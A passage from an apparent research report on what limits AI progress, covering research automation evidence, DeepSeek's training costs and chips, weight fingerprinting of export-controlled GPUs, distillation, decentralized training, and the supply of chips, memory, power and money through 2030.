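Tests outside the companies suggest smaller gains. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them,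 including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A gain in ECI may therefore overstate how much more a model can add to research.

### Data that would decide the question

The most valuable missing number is how fast algorithms are improving at the frontier. In Tadepalli's model, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The rate could be estimated if AI companies published the training compute of their models since 2024 and the inference compute those models need to reach a fixed score. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. There are no public data on spending for AI systems that do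 research.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the available evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Epoch AI has made a public list of more than sixty tasks with its own ratings, but compiled it from published work and brainstorming, without access to a company's records.

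Even a complete record of automation would not show whether experiments are the bottleneck. The most direct test would be for a company to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is expensive and suggest using AI labor in place of human labor to reduce the cost. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, which would be cheaper still.

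The survey may not be very informative, because doubling labor is too small a change to distinguish most of the possibilities. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, doubling labor alone raises research effort by 47% if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58 and by 33% if it is 0.5. With ten times as much labor, research effort rises 4.6-fold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second, and a trial could detect that difference much more easily. A company could give some teams ten times the usual budget for AI agents, hold every team's experimental compute constant, and compare how much each team's discoveries improved a large model.

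## What developers with fewer, weaker or scattered chips have achieved

Chip shortages offer a rough test of how much AI capability depends on hardware. No AI company has published a direct trial that gives research teams different amounts of hardware. Some developers have had fewer chips than the leaders, slower chips, or chips scattered around the world. If capability depends heavily on hardware, these developers should be well behind. The comparison is always imperfect, because most of them could still get some good chips, and all of them could learn from what richer companies had already built.

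### DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours

In October 2022 the US government began to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links to other chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
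|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Josephson compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released five months earlier. The Llama model took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and used better chips (H100s).

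Almost all of this saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, also a factor of 11. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, each chip in both runs sustained about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so DeepSeek got as much useful arithmetic out of an H800 as Meta got out of an H100. It did this partly by using 8-bit numbers for much of the work, while Meta used 16-bit ones, and partly by having the chips exchange data while they calculated.

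V3 was therefore an efficient model of a known kind. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) put its dimensions into standard formulas and predicted that training would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper concludes that the scaling laws still applied to DeepSeek. Mixture-of-experts models like V3 also predate the export controls, and much of the early work on them was done at Google, which had plenty of hardware.

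According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.6 million cost given for training V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If DeepSeek spent nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2024, the total would be about 28 million H800-hours, or $56 million. Nobody outside the company knows the real ratio. The $5.6 million also excludes the training of an early R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. This omission is probably small, since DeepSeek later put R1's training at about 147,000 H800-hours.

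Josephson takes DeepSeek's V3 as evidence that better algorithms can deliver real progress on limited hardware, but says its most valuable methods work best at large scale. He therefore expects export controls to make such methods harder to find and test, which would slow progress but not stop it.

### Training on Huawei's chips

Building a model entirely on Chinese chips is a stricter test. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, after encouragement from the Chinese authorities. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

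*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training. Training is harder on a new chip because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. A fault that would spoil one answer during inference can stop or corrupt the whole training run. DeepSeek's failure may therefore have had more to do with Ascend's software and reliability than with its speed. Huawei, which knows its own chips best, reported in 2025 that it had trained its 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

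Other groups have since gone further with DeepSeek's models. The Shenzhen government says a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips carried out full-parameter post-training, which adjusts every weight in the model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the same kind of work on the V4 family. Post-training at this scale is an advance because the cluster had to hold and update all 1.6 trillion parameters. But post-training can be a tiny part of training, as it was for V3, where it took 0.2% of the GPU-hours.

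DeepSeek has strong reasons to keep trying to use Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and that Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove its chips. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for its main software libraries. Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. They also report that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification, so the company sells many versions of the Ascend 950 and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

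DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). A competitive V5 would show that a leading developer can do without Nvidia, though not that it can do without large clusters of AI chips, because the Ascend is the same general kind of chip as Nvidia's.

### Which chips trained the 2026 models

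When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of the training, The Straits Times reports in *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. DeepSeek had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but had not said whether export bans covered them. Many people took V4 as proof that China could rely on its own hardware.

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published contrary evidence. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* identifies chips from traces in a model's published weights. Before training, software fills the weights with pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A GPU divides this job among its processor cores, so where each number lands depends on how many cores the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek,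 Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the counts as 132 for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, and 148 or 152 for the newer Blackwell generation. Training leaves a few of the original numbers almost unchanged, and DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced them.

DeepSeek's two V4 models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash all matched Blackwell. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US license, and nobody has reported one.

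The match looks strong. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. The Vietnamese news site Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* adds that a physical B300, a Blackwell chip, reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights in the smaller V4 model, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not. But the traces identify only the chip that created the starting weights. A developer could then have trained the model on other chips, and Huawei's statement could also be true of part of the work. Soha also reports that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and that the public code did not yet include data for V4-Pro.

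The traces do not reveal where the chips were, either. Chinese companies can apparently rent Blackwell chips abroad legally, according to Tom's Hardware.

If DePue is right, DeepSeek had some of the best chips in the world and was limited only by how many it had, so V4 is poor evidence about what weaker chips can do. Unemployment Labs estimates that pre-training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 GPUs. At its figure of roughly $70,000 per chip, 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs would cost $140 million to $175 million.

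Other Chinese models are better evidence. The newest ones that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) all had weights that matched Nvidia's Hopper chips, which date from 2022. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips that are not GPUs. DePue found no Nvidia trace in that model's weights, which supports Meituan's account but does not prove it.

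### How far behind the open-weight models are

The best open-weight models now come mostly from these Chinese developers, so the gap between those models and the best closed ones is a rough measure of how far the shortage has set the developers back. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its previous measurement. The four-month gap equals 8 points on the ECI, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

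Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show somewhat longer delays:

| Test | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning, V4-Pro | *DeepSeek-V4*, the developer's own estimate | 3 to 6 months |
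| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

These lags in measured ability are less than a year, even though V4-Pro's developer was about two years behind in training compute. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known run. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a fiftyfold increase takes nearly two and a half years. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the Grok figure includes reinforcement learning and the V4 figure does not.

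The gap could be larger than it looks. Developers who are catching up can aim their training at public tests, and comparisons on private tests have found gaps nearly twice as long. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models. The newsletter Interconnects points out that the results depend heavily on which tests are chosen. It also notes that standard evaluations give models only simple tools instead of the coding software they were trained to use, which could make the gap look smaller or larger than it is.

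The lag also measures only the models' results, not how their developers obtained them. The Decoder reports that a joint evaluation by the British and American government AI testing institutes found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at attacking computer systems, although it beat GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels of a test based on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder suggests distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, as one possible explanation.

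### Learning from a stronger model

The simplest kind of distillation requires only text generated by the teacher model. A developer sends the teacher many problems, collects its answers, perhaps discards the wrong ones, and trains the student model to predict the remaining answers token by token. Anyone who can use the teacher can do this, whether or not its owner approves. DeepSeek says it has not intentionally trained on data generated by OpenAI's models.

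A developer who has the teacher's weights can use its probabilities as well. DeepSeek built V4 partly in this way. It first trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then had one student write its own answers and compared its probabilities with the experts'. For each token, the program calculates

mismatch = Σ p(student) × ln[p(student) / p(teacher)]

and sums over all the tokens that could come next. The mismatch is zero when the two agree. If the student gives "7" and "8" a 50% chance each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51, and training shifts the student's weights towards "7".

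Learning a skill from a teacher model takes much less compute than discovering it through reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning has to generate about 1,000 answers to find one success, and the reward applies to the whole answer without identifying which steps mattered. A teacher model that can already solve the problem can provide the solution on the first try, with guidance at every token.

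The compute used to train a student model covers only copying an ability, not training the teacher model or running the failed experiments that came before it. Even without distillation, later developers avoid some failed experiments. Once OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, other developers knew the approach was worth pursuing.

A distilled model also depends on which requests its teacher will answer. US developers block many requests for help with hacking, so their models' answers contain few examples of the hardest attacks. This could explain Kimi K3's results, but so could a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning.

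Distilled models show that a small set of weights can be enough for capable AI, and that a modest training run can produce those weights when it has the right examples. It remains unclear whether anyone could produce those examples with little compute and without a stronger model.

### From 96 GPUs to a Commodore 64

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are far too large for such a card.

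Dettmers, who expects physical limits to end scaling soon, has shown how much a small group can do by building on other people's models. In 2024 he studied an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench, often because it misspelled function names. When his program matched each misspelled name to the nearest real one, the score rose to 7%, and making sure that every command ended properly raised it to 14%. Similar changes brought it to 24%, almost level with GPT-4o.

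He and four colleagues then built a coding agent called SERA, at first with 32 GPUs and later with 96. Their problem was training data. Other groups inserted bugs into working programs and ran tests to check that the bugs were real, which took more computing and staff than the team had. SERA's method is stranger and cheaper:

1. The software picks a random function in a working program and tells a teacher model that there is a bug somewhere downstream of it, although there usually isn't.
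2. The teacher looks around and changes something anyway, perhaps an unhandled case or some clumsy code.
3. A model writes a bug report to match the change.
4. The teacher starts again from the original program with only the report, and produces a second change.
5. The software compares the two changes line by line, and the overlap serves as a rough check on quality.

Dettmers says a student model with 32 billion parameters could match or beat its teacher on a private collection of code after a couple of GPU-days of training on that code.

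The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open-weight model from Z.ai. The student was Alibaba's Qwen 3, which had already been pre-trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 100,000 times what two GPU-days could supply. SERA is good evidence that a small team can adapt an advanced model and find new ways to train it, but it depended on two large training runs that other companies had paid for.

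Memory is becoming less of an obstacle to training on one machine. Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists MegaTrain, a 2026 method for training models with more than 100 billion parameters at full precision on a single GPU. The amount of computation is still an obstacle. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a 100-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one GPU about 110 years at the rate DeepSeek got from each H800.

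The smallest example is the 25,000-parameter Transformer on a Commodore 64. It uses one byte per parameter and fits in the computer's 64 kilobytes of memory. But it doesn't show how small a capable model can be, because 25,000 parameters can store very little human knowledge.

### Training across many sites

Developers could also try to combine many small clusters, but communication between them is slow. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text, and after every batch the groups average the changes they have computed for the weights. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, every site has to send about 20 gigabytes per batch. That takes 160 seconds over a connection of one gigabit a second, and a large run has many thousands of batches.

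DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets the sites talk much less often:

1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone for about 500 steps on its own share of the text.
3. Each subtracts its old weights from its new ones, and the sites average these differences.
4. The program applies the average to the old weights, with some momentum carried over from previous rounds, and sends everyone the result.
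5. The sites begin the next round from there.

The sites now communicate for 160 seconds once every 500 steps, which averages about a third of a second per step. With eight sites, DeepMind's small test models learned as well as they did with constant communication. However, the copies of a model can drift apart between rounds, which could make their average worse than any single copy.

The company Prime Intellect reproduced the method as OpenDiLoCo in 2024, then used it in a much larger run to train INTELLECT-1. That model had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens on machines spread over three continents. In early 2026 volunteers coordinated by the Templar project finished training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It is one of the largest models pre-trained over the ordinary internet.

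| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Fraction of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 5 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/50 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that continued while the compute used in frontier runs grew fivefold a year, decentralized runs would close a thousandfold gap in about five years. But the early decentralized runs were tiny, which made fast growth easy. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute grew about fivefold a year, the same rate as the frontier.

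DiLoCo does not let gaming cards replace AI chips, because every site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights and the values used to update them. For INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, that is about 160 gigabytes, and its contributors supplied servers with eight H100s each. Other methods split a single copy among many machines, but those machines have to exchange data much more often.

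Spreading training across many sites does not reduce the total computation, and may increase it slightly if the copies of the model drift apart. It is therefore evidence that developers don't need one giant building, but it provides little evidence about how much compute a model needs. Large companies can use the same methods to link their own data centers, so decentralized training won't necessarily help small developers catch up.

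### A new ability on a small budget

The strongest evidence against dependence on hardware would be a model that cost little to develop and could do something important that no other model could. Its developers could not have distilled that ability from another model.

The developer would have to start from random weights and use no outputs from stronger models, including the machine-written text now common on the web. The budget would have to cover every failed experiment as well as the final run. Outside evaluators would then test the model on new problems.

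Byrnes's estimate for training an AGI, 6 × 10²² FLOP, is a reasonable limit for testing the claim that advanced AI always needs large amounts of compute. The claim would be false if one team advanced the state of the art within that limit and a second team repeated the result. INTELLECT-1 used that much compute in its final run alone and produced a modest model, so present methods are far from what Byrnes thinks is possible.

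## How long chips, memory and power can keep growing

Developers with modest hardware have mostly built on advances first made with larger training runs. As long as that continues, the pace of progress in frontier AI depends partly on how fast industry can supply chips, memory and electricity, and on who pays for them.

### A forecast from 2024

The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* appeared in 2024. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

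| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training. A program has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, so extra chips can't shorten a step below some minimum time. Larger batches help, but beyond a certain size the extra text improves the model very little.

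Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first and chip production second, and it left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

The study's power forecast now looks too low. It was about 30 gigawatts (GW) for AI data centers in the United States in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centers worldwide had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, and a large share of them are in the United States.

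Training data has grown more slowly. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek has since used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, although much of that text is poor quality. Latency is still a distant limit, since the largest known training run, Grok 4's, would have to grow 6,000-fold to reach the low end of the study's range. Chip production has changed the most, because the shortage has moved from one component to another.

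### Lithography, wafers and packaging

The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and it builds only a few dozen a year. Chipmakers such as TSMC then need years to build and equip a factory. The 2024 study therefore projected that output of the most advanced wafers would grow by only 5% to 20% a year.

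Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after rising about sixfold in 2023. If each chip gets 62% faster a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the number sold each quarter is growing by about 54% a year.

The number of AI chips could grow faster than the supply of wafers because AI chips started with a small share of that supply. Two million H100s, about what Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024, would have used about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of circuits. Apple used around 90% of TSMC's capacity for its newest generation in 2023. Nvidia earns such high margins that it could outbid phone makers for the same production lines. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC gave all its advanced capacity to AI from 2024 to 2030, the available compute would be about ten times higher. Once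 AI chips used all the wafers, though, their number could grow only as fast as factory capacity.

The next step is packaging, in which a plant mounts the processor and its stacks of HBM on a shared base with very dense wiring. This was one of the two steps that most limited supply in 2024, when TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 35,000 within a year.

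Recent shipments suggest that packaging is no longer such a severe limit. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of two million H100s. Some of this increase may have come at the expense of other customers, but it would have been impossible if packaging plants could not increase output.

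### The memory shortage

HBM is now in shorter supply. It consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers and phones, so memory makers can produce more HBM by making less of other kinds of DRAM. Much of the increase in HBM production in 2024 came from this switch.

AI's demand for memory has raised prices for other buyers. The research firm TrendForce found that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to 24 Ore's *Altman kritikon përdorimin e RAM-it në kompjuterët personalë*. TrendForce expected a further rise of 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026) reports that the consultancy IDC expects computer shipments to fall by 11.3% this year and the average computer to cost 17% more. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling its Crucial brand of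 memory to consumers.

Companies disagree about how long the shortage will last. IDC expects no relief before the end of 2027, Intel expects the shortage to continue at least into 2027, and SK Hynix thinks it could last until 2030. SK Hynix knows its own construction plans, but it also profits when customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts.

ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Calls RAM In Home PCs 'Terrible' Amid Global Memory Shortage* (2026) reports that Altman complained on a podcast in October 2026 that scarce DRAM sits in home computers, where people use it "5% of the time". He was answering people who expect open-weight models on personal computers to replace data centers. If his figure were right, a gigabyte of memory in a busy data center could do up to 20 times as much work as one at home. He gave no source for the figure, and his company is one of the largest buyers of memory.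 But he has a point, because the world would need far more memory in total if everyone ran a large model at home than if they shared it.

High prices may not have attracted new memory producers because a factory takes years to build, and the shortage may have ended by the time it opens. This explanation is simpler than the one Altman gave the podcast's host, which was that the market's invisible hand was failing for the moment.

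### Whether the United States is short of power

Experts disagree more about electricity than about any other part of the supply chain. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* agrees that electricity is the bottleneck, but says the problem is getting permission to connect to the grid, not a shortage of energy.

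Before a new power plant or data center can connect, the grid operator has to simulate how it would change power flows at peak demand and decide which lines need upgrading. Operators study requests roughly in the order they arrive, and applying costs little, so developers apply for projects they may never build. When a developer withdraws a project, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000. The median wait for a power plant to connect rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. In October 2025, developers were seeking 143.5 GW for data centers on the main Texas grid, where demand had never exceeded 85.9 GW.

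Epoch AI's researchers think power will limit AI less than most people suppose. Ostrovsky (2026) argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the supply will probably keep up, mainly because power is cheap compared with chips. According to the 2024 study, an H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Building a gas plant to supply that power would cost at most about $4,000 per chip, and running the plant would cost about $2,000 more, together adding 20% to the price of the chip. Epoch AI expected that figure to reach 40% by 2030, because newer chips use more power per dollar spent on them.

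Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, is a more recent check. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion and its power capacity at 1.1 GW. At the study's higher price of $2,500 per kilowatt, a gas plant of that size would cost $2.75 billion, less than a tenth of the data center's cost. Waiting for power could easily cost more than the plant. If half the $35 billion went on chips, and they lost a quarter of their value during a year in storage because better ones had come out, the owner would lose over $4 billion.

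This is why developers bring their own generators. When xAI's first data center in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts (MW) from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site.

Data centers could also free a lot of grid capacity by using less power at peak times. Grid operators build for a few hours of peak demand each year, and much of the system sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, the existing US grid could supply another 76 GW. CFR, the foreign-policy institute, cites a Duke University estimate of roughly 100 GW without new power plants or lines. So far this is mostly a proposal. Data center operators dislike interrupting work on expensive chips, and pausing a training run safely takes engineering effort.

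These sources disagree partly because they address different questions. CSIS and Works in Progress look at how quickly a project can get electricity through the usual channels, which are slow. Epoch AI looks at whether a rich buyer can get it some other way at a price worth paying, and so far such buyers can. The shortage that matters also changes from month to month. Altman said in November 2026 that OpenAI had at various times run short of memory, server assembly, data center space or "some random component", according to Infobae.

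### Building the sites

The largest sites now draw as much power as a big city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to their computing hardware:

| Site | November 2026 | When complete |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX, which owns xAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
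| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

Since mid-2024, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months. If the record grows from New Carlisle's present capacity to Fairwater's in the second quarter of 2028, it will have doubled about every 16 months. That may be an early sign of slowing, but Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that developers take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after breaking ground, so a larger site could still be started in 2027 and finished by 2028.

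Builders also run into smaller problems. Transformers, which adjust the voltage of incoming power, have been so hard to get that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own, a manager there told The Information. Other projects were delayed because a gas pipeline had no spare capacity or because fiber work flooded a nearby aquifer.

Neighbors can stop a data center project even when it has secured power and parts. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near xAI's turbines in Memphis. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of US projects that opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and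 March 2025. Grid operators sometimes halt new data centers themselves, as Ireland's did around Dublin in the early 2020s.

A few companies hope to avoid grid limits and local opposition by putting data centers in orbit, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight. Google plans to launch two test satellites carrying its TPUs by early 2027, and SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. Both companies would need much cheaper launches, large radiators to shed heat, and chips that can run for years without repair. Even then, they would save mainly on electricity, which is a small part of the cost, and they would still need the same scarce chips and memory.

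### Who pays

In June 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, or 2% of US GDP. It estimated worldwide data center spending at almost $1 trillion.

Until recently, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle could pay for construction with cash from their other businesses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their combined capital spending was on course to overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or spend savings. Smaller firms are already under financial strain. The Bulgarian news site Fakti reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, paid $846 million in interest in one quarter, and that its shares have lost a third of their value this year. The debt of IREN, a similar company, rose from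 $216 million to $4.43 billion.

In November Altman warned chipmakers that several of them might be counting on the same orders. Each plans its production assuming that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others will buy huge volumes, but those customers can deploy only a limited number of data centers. He added that supply still lags behind demand for now. Micron has signed contracts for over 75% of its deliveries in fiscal 2027, and AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% that year. Nvidia's chief executive says OpenAI has committed to 12 GW of computing infrastructure by 2030.

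If the orders do overlap, a glut would give developers cheap chips for a year or two, and then suppliers with heavy losses would cancel their next factories. Some of the demand also depends on the suppliers' own money. Companies that Nvidia has invested in could account for about a quarter of its revenue next year, so a fall in Nvidia's profits could leave those customers less able to buy from it.

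Spending growth must slow at some point, whatever happens to orders. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has risen fourfold since March 2023, or between 50% and 60% a year. After four more years at that rate, the Carnegie figure would rise from 2% of today's GDP to more than 10%.

### What fivefold growth would require

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year. Each year, training runs have become about 20% longer and chips about 62% faster, which together nearly double compute (1.2 × 1.62 = 1.94). Most of the remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from using more chips in each run.

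The length of training runs has the clearest limit. Leading runs lasted 70 to 100 days in 2024, and if they keep getting 20% longer each year, they will last most of a year by 2030. Epoch AI doubts that developers will train for more than a year, because better methods would arrive before the run finished.

The growth in chips per run is harder to sustain. The number of AI chips sold is growing by only about 54% a year, so the largest run has to take a bigger share of the world's chips each year. That share can still rise, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, and companies spend most of their research compute on experiments instead of final runs. But paying customers want the same chips, and Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Once the share stops rising, the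 largest run can grow only as fast as the total computing power of the chips produced, about 2.5-fold a year. If budgets stopped growing too, the largest run would grow by only about 40% a year, as computation gets cheaper.

The table starts from Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and runs to July 2030. The last column scales Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 GW with 2030 chips.

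| Scenario | Growth a year | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend continues | 5-fold | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 47 GW |
| Runs stop getting longer | 4.2-fold | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | 20 GW |
| Share of the world's chips stops rising too | 2.5-fold | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 GW |
| Chip production also slows | 2-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 0.5 GW |
| Budgets stop growing | 1.4-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 0.1 GW |

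The top row seems very unlikely. Ostrovsky projects that all US AI data centers together could draw 100 GW in 2030 if the present trend holds. The training run in that row would take almost half of that, slightly more than Epoch AI thought any developer could gather. The twofold path needs less power than New Carlisle has today, so a shortage of electricity alone could not push growth that low. Epoch AI's target of 2 × 10²⁹ requires 3.3-fold growth, which is demanding but possible if developers keep moving chips into larger runs.

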